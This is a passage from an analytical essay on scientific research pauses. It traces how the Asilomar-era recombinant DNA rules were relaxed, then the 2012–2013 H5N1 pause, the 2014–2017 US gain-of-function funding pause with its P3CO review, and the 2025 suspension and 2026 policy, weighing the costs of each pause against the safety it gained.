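NIH made no substantial change to the Asilomar restrictions until the end of 1978, nearly four years after the conference. In February 1978, Berg drafted a sequel to his 1974 letter, writing that more than 250 studies had given "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". Distillations reports that he never published it because the push for legislation in Congress was already fading.

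LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH advisory committee, blames the delay mainly on how the Guidelines were drafted. They allowed for amendment but set out no clear process for making changes promptly, so a proposal to revise them could look like an attempt to break them. Walters adds, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, that an activist health secretary and a Congress that seemed ready to create a new regulator may have slowed things further. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the first to urge caution, worried that the committee was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

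Curtiss, who had built the safer bacterium, also changed his mind. According to the National Library of Medicine, he came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and asked NIH to ease the containment rules for them.

In September 1979 the advisory committee voted for a broad exemption for work with K-12. Opponents protested that disabled strains had survived better than expected in people, that *E. coli* had also survived longer than predicted in sewage plants and on laboratory benches, and that nobody had answered several questions raised at Falmouth. These were good reasons to doubt the survival estimates behind the EK scale but weaker reasons to expect disease, since a bacterium can live in a sewer without harming anyone. In January 1980 NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. By then it was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects.

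Accounts differ on whether the Guidelines became voluntary in 1981. Distillations states that they did. According to Walters, some of the Asilomar organisers proposed a voluntary code and the abolition of the committee, but NIH instead relaxed the rules further and kept the committee. His version fits the later record better, because Grace quotes a 2010 account in which compliance was still a condition of NIH funding. NIH had also recently enforced the rules against Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who used recombinant DNA techniques on two patients abroad in 1980 without authorisation. The penalties affected his existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years.

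By about 1982 the committee had essentially finished the task the Asilomar participants foresaw for it, and local institutions handled the little laboratory oversight that remained.

### What the halt bought and what the rules bought

The seven-month halt, from July 1974 to February 1975, produced plans but very little protection. Curtiss circulated an account of the conditions under which *E. coli* might be dangerous, and the working groups gathered information from colleagues and drafted their reports. Nobody had a certified weakened host by the end, and the large tests of the hazard came years later. Church told Grace that microbiologists already knew how easy it was to weaken bacteria, and that most of the effort to do so came after the Asilomar meeting.

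People might have made these plans without stopping any experiments. In January 1973, before any halt, Berg and Pollack brought nearly 100 scientists to Asilomar to discuss the hazards of biological research, including tumour viruses and pipetting cultures by mouth. The participants concluded that the risks were within their control, and Grace finds that laboratories had still done little about such hazards by 1975. Scientists at the second conference had a motive to agree that their predecessors had lacked, because they could not return to certain experiments until they did. The halt therefore probably helped to produce the agreement. But the lawyers' warnings and the prospect of NIH rules also encouraged agreement, and no one can say how much each contributed.

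NIH adopted the conference's graded containment the next day, so protective measures were in place when most work resumed. Experiments that needed weakened bacteria remained on hold. Few halts achieve this, and it is the strongest point in favour of the 1974 sequence.

Under the rules, biochemists who had never trained with dangerous microbes had to learn safe handling, and laboratories built better facilities. Berg and Church both count the encouragement of physical safety precautions among Asilomar's most important results. These precautions were useful regardless of how dangerous recombinant DNA was, because the same people were handling natural viruses and bacteria that could infect them.

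The risk from novel organisms, which prompted the halt, was almost nil, so the halt probably did very little to protect against them. It may have given modest protection against ordinary laboratory infections, though most of that gain is due to the rules.

### Whether the precautions would have stopped a real danger

In her 2015 study, Grace similarly finds that the feared dangers "appear to have been close to non-existent" and that the episode improved laboratory safety. She does not treat the false alarm as proof of bad judgement, since a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions. Berg told her that the committee members thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that none could say the risk was zero.

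Grace then asks what would have happened if the danger had been real, supposing that organisms escape about once a month and that good procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures would prevent half the harm from an organism that causes a stomach ache, but if the organism would destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month.

This result depends on how often escapes happen. If they occur on average once every *T* years, halving the rate raises the expected wait for the first one from *T* to 2*T*. Halving the rate would add a thousand years if escapes happened once in a thousand years. Moderate containment is therefore valuable against rare accidents, but it gives little protection against frequent ones when a single escape would be disastrous. Nobody in 1975 knew whether escapes would be rare or frequent, and the discovery that disabled hosts could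 survive lowers any estimate of how much the precautions would have helped.

It is also unclear whether the scientists would have stopped for longer had the danger looked worse. They could have responded to somewhat greater danger by moving an experiment to a higher containment level or adding it to the list of those to defer, but they could not easily have created a level above the highest one. Halting a large part of the field for a long time would have been a much greater sacrifice than giving up two types of experiment for seven months.

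Grace doubts that the scientists would have managed it without strong evidence of harm. Many wanted to get back to work and keep the government out, and a significant minority thought nobody should ever restrict science. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack, whose telephone call had prompted Berg to stop, admitted he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own work had been at stake.

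There was some pressure in the opposite direction. The writer Henry Bourne, relying on Cohen and Boyer, suggests that the atmosphere at Asilomar left some scientists afraid to oppose the recommendations. If he is right, a respected group calling for a longer halt might have won more support than scientists' private views would suggest. But Grace's doubt is still reasonable, because the organisers at Asilomar were looking for a way to resume and accepted one before anyone had properly evaluated the hazards.

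### Delay, politics and public trust

Scientists complained at the time that caution had delayed their research by years. Watson recalled being depressed about Asilomar because he could not tell whether the delay would last six months or several years. It turned out to be "a couple of year delay", during which he thought about regulations instead of science. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the advisory committee together set recombinant DNA research back by two or three years at most. For work that resumed after the conference, the halt accounts for only seven months of that delay. It did not delay research in the many areas that the 1974 letter did not cover.

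The later rules caused most of the delay, which affected some fields more than others. In 1977, researchers could not use the technique at all on *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that produce most important antibiotics. According to Fornell (1977), in *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, the Guidelines required P4 laboratories, which did not exist, and certified safe strains, which would have needed much more development. Industrial researchers nevertheless applauded the safety aspects of the rules. The delay to medicine seems to have been limited, since human insulin made with recombinant DNA entered clinical trials in 1980.

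The political burden fell heavily on a few people. One bill's sponsor, Representative Richard Ottinger, wanted fines of up to $50,000 and prison terms for violations. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a licensing commission on which scientists would have been a minority. Berg spent much of his time at council meetings and hearings, and told a senator that for him and many colleagues the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". In 1977 he declined to answer when a television interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out. Fredrickson, the NIH director, estimated that he spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978.

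In Berg's view, the scientists' openness won public trust, a benefit to set against these costs. In an essay for the Nobel Prize website, he credits the conference with identifying, evaluating and ultimately mitigating the "perceived" risks. Walters agrees that openness raised public confidence, and contrasts it with the false reassurances given about the blood supply in the early years of AIDS.

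The evidence that the halt won scientists public trust is mixed. Fredrickson writes that many critics became less tolerant once they learned what scientists had discussed at Asilomar, and that more than five years of recrimination followed. The bills in Congress failed, but Berg told Grace that people lost interest in banning the research because of its commercial prospects. Any trust the scientists won did not carry over to genetically modified crops, as the later European halt shows.

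Baltimore believes that things would have been much worse had the scientists stayed silent. He may be right, because journalists or activists would probably have raised the alarm eventually, and the scientists would have looked as if they had hidden the danger. But the scientists could have spoken openly without a halt. The halt itself made their concern more believable, since people who give up experiments they want to do are unlikely to be exaggerating their worries.

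### What decades without an incident show

Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without incident, and that nobody had documented a hazard to public health. The halt and the rules may have prevented harm, or the hazard may have been negligible all along, and the absence of incidents alone cannot show which.

No accidents came to light after NIH relaxed its containment rules between 1978 and 1982, although the number of experiments was rising fast. If strict containment had been holding back a serious danger, accidents should have become more common. Laboratories also replaced the weakened strain chi-1776 with more convenient ones, and the weakened bacteria had never been as weak as people supposed. The long record is good evidence that the danger was small, so it counts against the claim that the halt prevented disasters.

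A rough calculation shows how this evidence grew stronger. If *n* independent experiments of the same kind produce no incident, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the risk per experiment is below 3/*n*. The 250 studies in Berg's 1978 draft could therefore rule out only a risk above roughly 1 in 80 per study. That limit is far too high to reassure anyone about epidemics, so his case then had to rest on biological reasoning like that at Falmouth. With 100 million incident-free experiments, the limit falls to 3 in 100 million.

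This calculation assumes that people would notice an incident, but a mild infection in a laboratory worker could easily pass for an ordinary illness. It also treats the experiments as equally risky, although most involve harmless genes. Berg made an exception for people who wanted to clone "really nasty things", and any such experiments took place in specialised facilities. Recombinant DNA techniques have also been deliberately misused. After the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that its weapons scientists had used them to engineer pathogens. Church described to Grace how other researchers made a virus more dangerous by accident, when they added a gene called IL-4 to mousepox expecting to make it less harmful.

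## A funding pause: gain-of-function research, 2012–2017

The mousepox researchers had made a virus more dangerous by accident, but by 2011 two influenza laboratories had set out to make one more transmissible. They worked on H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people who caught it but did not pass from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. They wanted to know whether the wild virus could acquire the same ability.

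The dispute began in December 2011, when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on legitimate research that others could misuse, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave key details out of the two papers. The board reversed its recommendation in March 2012, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, and the journals printed both in full. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the dispute showed the United States had no general policy on research that could create a pandemic pathogen.

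### Sixty days that became a year

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research that led to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. The idea came partly from the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to a *ScienceInsider* report summarised in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota.

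The two halts had different purposes. Berg's committee had called for a halt because nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were. The influenza researchers assured the public that their work had been safe, and said they needed time to explain its benefits and let governments consider their policies. Fouchier called it "a pity that it has come to this" and conceded that the group also feared the government would stop the research.

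Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded both studies, thought 60 days was a reasonable start and said researchers were worried about an open-ended moratorium. Michael Osterholm, a member of the NSABB, called it "overambitious" to expect an international plan in that time.

Osterholm was right. In mid-February a World Health Organization meeting recommended that the pause continue until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety conditions for further work, and the researchers agreed. Less than a month after it was announced, the pause no longer had a fixed end date and instead depended on decisions by many governments. By October the organisers were tired of waiting. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued that it was unreasonable to hold everyone back until every country had made a final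 decision.

On 23 January 2013, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared the pause over in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (2013). It had lasted 369 days, about six times its stated length. They argued that some countries had met its aims and others were close to doing so. According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), the Netherlands was ready but the United States was not. Fouchier could therefore restart the part of his work that NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for American rules.

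The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, issued those rules on 21 February 2013, setting seven criteria for funding such H5N1 work. A proposal also had to pass a review above the level of the agency that wanted to fund it. Epstein thinks the most important criterion was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Without that criterion, a laboratory could build a pathogen that would threaten people only if it got out of the laboratory.

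Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the end of the pause "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. *Nature*'s editors agreed that nobody had done this, but they thought the claimed benefits had come under closer scrutiny during the year. The researchers who wanted to resume had also judged for themselves whether the conditions for resuming were met. The scientists at Asilomar could be criticized for the same thing, but they had agreed on containment rules for everyone before they went back to work.

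### The accidents of 2014

The next pause followed accidents that did not involve modified viruses. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exposed its own staff to live anthrax and sent another laboratory a supposedly mild bird flu sample contaminated with H5N1. NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier.

These were among the best-equipped laboratories in the country. If they could lose track of smallpox, critics reasoned, an enhanced influenza virus could also get out. In July, scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had completed a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits and a comparison with safer methods. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier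 and Kawaoka, replied that laboratories could do the work safely. Its members added that the results of such research are often unexpected, which makes accurate risk-benefit analysis difficult.

The White House asked federal laboratories to suspend normal business and review their safety procedures. Then, on 17 October, it stopped some of the funding.

### What the October 2014 notice covered

The U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. Researchers could still test natural strains unless they expected the tests to enhance a virus.

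The notice applied to every federal agency, although only HHS had funded the studies that began the dispute. An agency head could make an exception for research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein stresses the word "urgently", which excluded even necessary research if it could wait for the new policy.

The pause was to last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" produced a new policy on gain-of-function research. Officials estimated that gathering advice would take six months and writing the policy three, and they aimed to finish in under a year.

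The notice only encouraged researchers with existing federal money, and those with none, to join a voluntary pause. In practice, NIH went further with its own grantees. Fouchier received stop-work orders that October, and HHS reports that two projects funded since 2013 had to spend their money on other research. When NIH lifted the pause, it described it as covering "new or continuation funding", which explains how a rule about new money could interrupt a project already under way.

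### How many projects stopped, and why some restarted

When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said that it had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted 10 of them (Scientific American, *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted* (McNeil, 2017) adds that five of the exempted projects concerned influenza and five MERS. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) instead reports 18 projects stopped and 7 exempted. By either count, 11 projects never received an exemption.

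The first exemptions came within about two months. Several groups had been adapting the MERS virus to make mice ill so they could test vaccines and drugs on the animals. Mice are mammals, so the work fell under the notice. At a public meeting in December 2014, the researchers argued that the changes were likely to make the virus worse for mice but not for people. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the ferret studies, agreed and said it was reasonable to end the moratorium for coronavirus work altogether. The next day NIH told Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland and others that they could continue, according to NPR's *NIH allows restart of MERS research that had been questioned* (2014).

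The official test for an exemption was urgency, and research on a new disease with no vaccine could probably meet it. But Inglesby was persuaded by an argument about whether the work belonged in the pause at all. The pause's wording was too broad, and officials seem to have used exemptions partly to correct it. Fouchier asked the government to define the experiments of concern more precisely, so that he could proceed with the others, rather than applying for an exemption.

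### What the pause could not reach

The government could only ask privately funded laboratories to stop, because, as Epstein points out, no executive policy can bind them unless Congress has passed a law to support it. The government also had no way to find out whether anyone outside its grant system had joined the voluntary pause. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and a leading critic of the experiments, wanted the halt extended to privately funded work.

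The pause affected some research abroad because American money funded it. In Fouchier's Dutch laboratory, it stopped only the projects that NIH paid for. In 2013, the laboratory had already used other funding to restart some H5N1 work while its American grants stayed frozen.

The pause also depended on how NIH, which wanted the results of the research it funded, interpreted its own rule. NIH decided that a grant for bat coronavirus research, part of it at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, fell outside the definition, but required the researchers to stop and report back if any modified strain grew more than ten times as well as the original. After the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, critics argued that the pause should have covered this project. NIH says the project's viruses were too different genetically to have produced the pandemic virus, whose origin remains unsettled. Epstein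 thinks NIH was entitled to its decision, given how much judgement the wording required.

### The Gryphon assessment

The government asked the NSABB first to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits, and then to recommend a policy. The board finished the first task on 5 May 2015, 200 days into the pause, when it approved its *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* (2015). The original timetable called for final recommendations by that date, but the board had agreed only on how someone else should do the analysis.

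Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, carried out the eight-month study described in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016). Casagrande led the study, which covered influenza viruses and coronaviruses. It included a quantitative assessment of accidents, a partly quantitative assessment of theft and misuse, and an assessment of benefits. Its main question was how much the risk changes when a laboratory works with an enhanced virus instead of the natural one.

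Gryphon compared risks in this way partly because no one had the data needed to estimate how often laboratory accidents occur and how often they lead to infections outside the laboratory. The firm could therefore estimate relative risk but not absolute risk.

Let *p* be the yearly chance that work on a natural strain starts a pandemic, and suppose that enhancing the strain multiplies that chance by *k*. The enhancement then adds a risk of (*k* − 1)*p*. As a hypothetical example, suppose *k* is 5. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the added risk is 4 in 10,000 a year, which few people would accept for a modest gain in knowledge. If *p* is 1 in a million, the added risk is 4 in a million. Funders can use a study that gives only *k* to rank experiments by danger and identify precautions that matter, but not to decide whether a particular experiment's benefits justify its risks.

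Fouchier had predicted something like this in 2014. He thought a quantitative analysis would be "close to impossible" and that, whatever the numbers, "in the end it will still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere". He was mostly right, although his opponents could answer that rankings would still improve the judgement, and that the missing data were themselves a reason for caution.

Critics also had little time to examine the work. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015), a fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, complained that he had less than a month to read a thousand pages before the board met in January 2016. He limited his comments to the chapter on accidents. The pause had by then lasted more than fourteen months, so the rush resulted from how the earlier months had been used.

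NIH also commissioned *Gain-of-Function Research*, a review of the ethics of the research, and the National Academies held two symposia, in December 2014 and March 2016.

### The advisory board's recommendations

NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) went through public discussion in January and March 2016, and the board delivered its final version that May. It proposed extra review for a small class of work, which it called "gain-of-function research of concern". A project belonged to this class if researchers could reasonably expect it to generate a pathogen that was both

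- likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread in people, and
- likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death in people.

The 2014 notice had named three groups of viruses and counted any enhancement in mammals. The board's definition depended on what an experiment was likely to produce, regardless of the starting organism. It could include an enhanced Ebola virus but would exclude a mouse-adapted virus that posed no new threat to people. Epstein considers this change a significant advance, since it was the first time US policy on dual-use research had defined its scope by risk instead of by a list.

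Some researchers objected that nobody can know in advance what an experiment will produce, or there would be no reason to do it. Epstein answers that any rule for preventing dangerous experiments has to rely on expectations, because waiting for the result defeats the purpose.

A project in this class would need to satisfy eight principles before it could receive funding, most of them from the 2013 rules. The board added explicit requirements that the potential benefits to society justify the risks and that the research be ethically justifiable. It expected that surveillance, vaccine production and the study of circulating strains would generally not need the extra review, but any study that created a pathogen with both properties would.

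### The White House guidance and the eleven months after it

On 9 January 2017 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published guidance that closely followed the board's recommendations. It replaced "gain-of-function" with a new term, "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", and included the criterion that such a pathogen be a credible source of a future human pandemic. Contrary to the board's advice, it exempted surveillance and vaccine work outright.

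Under the guidance, a department could resume funding such research only after setting up its own review. HHS set up its review on 19 December 2017 with a framework known as P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". This met the exit condition set in 2014, and NIH lifted its pause the same day, ending it after 1,159 days.

| Stage | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 6 months | 19 months, to May 2016 |
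| Writing and adopting the policy | 3 months | 19 months, to December 2017 |
| Whole pause | Under 12 months | 38 months |

The second stage overran its estimate by far more than the first did. The White House guidance took seven and a half months, and the HHS framework took another eleven.

A second step was legally necessary because, as Epstein explains, the White House office had no authority to bind departments and could only recommend what they should adopt. This does not explain why the step took eleven months, since HHS adopted the definition and the eight principles almost unchanged, in a six-page framework. The change of president is a plausible cause of the delay. The White House issued its guidance eleven days before the Trump administration took office, and officials appointed by the new government had to adopt a policy that their predecessors had written.

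Officials were also under little pressure to act quickly. The one-year timetable was only a goal, and nothing happened when the government missed it. The funding stayed frozen until the government adopted a policy.

HHS is the only department that has met the condition of adopting a review process, so in Epstein's reading the 2014 pause still applied to the others in 2025. Even at NIH, the end of the pause did not restart every project. *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies* reported that on the day of the announcement officials had not decided what to do about a handful of influenza and MERS studies. Two of the stopped projects went to the new reviewers in 2018 and regained funding in 2019, more than four years after losing it.

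### The case against the pause

Virologists argued that the pause held up work on surveillance and vaccines. Their best example was MERS, which had killed about a third of the roughly 2,100 people known to have caught it by the end of 2017. Researchers wanted to test treatments on mice that the virus makes sick, and the government stopped their funding without warning. But the exemptions limited the delay to about two months for the groups that received them in December 2014.

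The complaint about surveillance is harder to assess. The pause stopped research meant to show surveillance teams which mutations to look for and vaccine makers which strains to prepare for, but it never covered collecting and sequencing natural viruses. Fouchier and colleagues had argued for these benefits of the research in 2012, and Kawaoka argued in GBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) that the risk already existed in nature, so failing to study it was the real danger. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the NSABB during the pause, similarly called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist".

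The strength of this argument depends on how well a mutation found in one laboratory strain predicts what other strains will do. Lipsitch thinks it predicts little, because every strain in nature is different. Inglesby says there are serious debates about whether such projects help surveillance programmes in practice. Fouchier and his co-authors conceded that the research might not lead to immediate applications, since basic knowledge accumulates slowly. Their concession weakens any claim that the pause prevented a particular vaccine or warning, but the pause may still have caused a more gradual loss that nobody can measure.

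The burden on researchers is better documented. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, said that colleagues' work had been in limbo and that much time had been spent justifying it. Kawaoka's team had used a system without live virus to continue studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, and planned to propose the live-virus experiments once the pause ended. The pause had pushed at least one laboratory towards a safer method, but its leader did not regard that method as a full substitute.

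### The case for the pause

Supporters of the pause were mainly worried about human error. Lipsitch thought a virus was most likely to escape from a laboratory through a worker who left without knowing they were infected, since "a human is better at spreading viruses than an aerosol". Better buildings would do little to prevent that. He also believed the experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic, and so did not justify even a small risk of causing one.

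This hazard was better established than the one that worried Berg. H5N1 was already lethal, and the disputed experiments were meant to find out whether it could spread. The funding pause therefore does better on the third check on safety gained, whether the feared risk was real, although Gryphon could not say how large the risk was.

The pause also prevented any accidents the 11 stopped projects would have had during that time. The formula for safety gained leaves this out because it compares risks only on the day work resumes. If each experiment carries a risk, going three years without the experiments is a benefit, provided that nobody else does them in the meantime.

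The pause had improved oversight only modestly by the day work resumed. The new rules covered any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, but HHS had been reviewing the most notorious kind of H5N1 experiment since 2013. Collins said he did not consider the new policy "a particularly significant change", because it regularised a process that NIH already followed case by case. Lipsitch called it "a small step forward". Ebright objected that the benefits had only to justify the risks, not outweigh them, and Inglesby would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended.

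HHS probably also could have written better rules without stopping funding. When another bird flu, H7N9, began killing people in China in the spring of 2013, the department extended its H5N1 review to cover the new virus by August without a funding pause. A halt might still have helped by giving scientists a reason to press for a decision, as it probably did at Asilomar. But few people had that reason in this case, because only 11 projects remained stopped and the researchers with the most urgent work had already received exemptions.

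## What replaced the funding pause, and the second suspension of 2025–2026

When NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, 11 projects still had no federal money for the experiments the pause had stopped. Any that involved an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen now had to pass HHS's new P3CO review before restarting. P3CO still governed this research in May 2025, when an executive order suspended the work again, one day before a broader policy was due to replace P3CO.

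### How P3CO review worked

P3CO added a stage between NIH's ordinary assessment of a proposal and the release of money:

1. Scientists judged the proposal's merit in NIH's usual peer review.
2. The NIH institute that wanted to fund the project decided whether it could reasonably be expected to involve an enhanced pathogen. If so, the institute referred it to HHS with an analysis of the risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.
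3. A review group at HHS measured the project against the eight principles and considered whether a safer method could answer the same question. The group could accept the project, ask for changes or reject it.
4. The institute made the final decision and wrote any changes into the terms of the award.

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that deals with health emergencies, publishes the official record, *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. It lists four projects, all from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID).

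| Project | Referred | HHS's view of the enhanced-pathogen work | What NIAID funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | The project, from 2019 |
| Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | The project, from 2019 to August 2020 |
| Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | 2019 | Not acceptable as proposed | Only the other parts, until March 2021 |
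| An unnamed project, mostly enhanced-pathogen work | 2024 | Not acceptable as proposed | Nothing |

The two projects referred to the HHS group in 2018 were among those the funding pause had stopped. The group found no safer method that would have answered the same questions equally well. It asked for changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, and NIAID made those changes conditions of the awards.

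### Criticism and defence of P3CO

Four referrals in more than seven years is very few for a funder of NIH's size. Critics blame the second step, because the institute that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it to HHS. Redfield and Moffit (2026), in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, argue that an independent commission should replace NIH as the final authority for approving risky grants. Redfield is a former director of the CDC, and Moffit works on health policy at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

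The definition also limited how many projects were covered, since it could exclude a virus altered to spread easily but kill only a small share of the people it infected. COVID-19 has since killed millions of people, although most of those infected survived.

Outsiders could learn little about how HHS reached its decisions. ASPR's record gives the outcomes but not the reviewers' names or analyses. HHS withholds all information about the proposal it rejected in 2024, on the ground that nobody funded it. This protects a scientist's unpublished ideas, but nobody outside government can check whether the group set a sensible limit.

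The best defence of the framework is that its reviewers approved none of the four projects as submitted and turned down the enhanced-pathogen work in two. The advisory board had also intended the extra review for a small class of experiments, so a short list is roughly what it asked for. But the same record also supports the critics, because if every project that reached the reviewers needed changes or a refusal, some that NIH never referred might well have needed them too.

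### Whether the 2014–2017 pause made the work safer

The pause does fairly well on the first check, whether it led to extra protective work, because the policy review that produced P3CO began with the pause. But HHS had extended its bird flu rules to H7N9 without a pause, so it might have adopted P3CO without one too.

The funding pause passes the second check within HHS, because P3CO was in force when funding resumed and NIAID released no money for the two referred projects until they had passed review. It also passes the third check, because the feared risk was real, though nobody knows how large it was.

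The gain seems small, mainly because P3CO changed so few of the stopped projects. Suppose each of the 11 projects carried the same yearly risk *r*, all of them eventually resumed, and the new terms halved the risk of the two that HHS reviewed. The total yearly risk would fall from 11*r* to 10*r*, or by about 9 per cent. This understates the gain if the two were the most dangerous of the 11, as they may have been, but overstates it if NIAID would have imposed similar terms anyway. NIAID had funded both projects through arrangements that allowed it to add special conditions.

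The 2019 and 2024 refusals probably prevented more risk than the changes to the first two projects, because NIH did not fund the refused experiments at all. How much the pause contributed to those refusals depends on whether HHS would have adopted something like P3CO without it. The pause probably reduced risk, but only slightly by the time funding resumed.

### The 2024 policy that never took effect

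In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy meant to replace P3CO a year later. It combined oversight of *dual-use research of concern*, legitimate work whose results someone could misuse, with oversight of pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, the new name for what P3CO had reviewed. OSTP extended the aims of oversight beyond public health to agriculture, food security, the economy and national security.

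According to *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025), the new rules would also have barred federal funding for either kind of research in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. NIH told its grantees in January 2025 how it would apply the policy, and universities prepared to start complying on 6 May.

On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. NIH withdrew its instructions two days later. Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered. This uncertainty mattered less for the most dangerous experiments, because the suspension meant NIH would not fund them. It remained for dual-use work outside the suspension, and the stronger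 rules that universities had prepared for never came into force.

### What Executive Order 14292 stopped

The order required federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Agencies had to suspend funding for such research in the United States at least until OSTP finished the new policy. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

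From 7 May, NIH refused new applications for this kind of work. Its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, ended support for the foreign projects and suspended the rest immediately. NIH also told grantees to search their own research for anything that met the definition and report it by 30 June, twelve days later.

The 2025 halt was broader and stricter than the one in 2014. The earlier notice named three groups of viruses, while the new definition covered any infectious agent or toxin. NIH exempted several projects from the first pause but said it would accept no requests for exceptions to the second.

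The suspension was tied to a new oversight policy and had no end date. OSTP had 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to write the policy, and funding did not resume when it missed that deadline. Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reported that NIH would resume funding in countries that posed no threat once the new oversight was in effect. NIH itself was more guarded, suspending the work "at least until" the government implemented the policy, which left open the possibility that some of it would never resume.

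### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

OSTP approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July, 449 days after the order. OSTP's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that meets two tests. The work must be likely enough to change a biological agent in a harmful way, and the result must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses in agriculture.

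Work meets the first test if it seeks or achieves any of these outcomes, or carries a substantial risk of doing so:

- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
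- recreating an agent that has died out or been eradicated.

OSTP counts the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules, under the first of these outcomes.

The policy sorts federally funded research into four groups:

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| *Potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the outcomes and to serious harm | Allowed if a review finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research |
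| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad by an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
| Research that could threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

P3CO allowed researchers to create an enhanced pathogen if the benefits justified the risks. Under the new policy, reviewers mainly decide whether a project is dangerous research, and the government may not fund it if it is. Researchers must submit a plan for changing the experiments so that no dangerous research takes place. The two bird flu projects that HHS approved in 2018 would probably be ineligible now if they still aimed to make the viruses more transmissible in mammals.

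OSTP still wants reviewers to weigh the value of new vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. Adapting the MERS virus to mice, for example, changes the range of animals it can infect, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the government can fund that work depends on whether the altered virus could cause serious harm to society.

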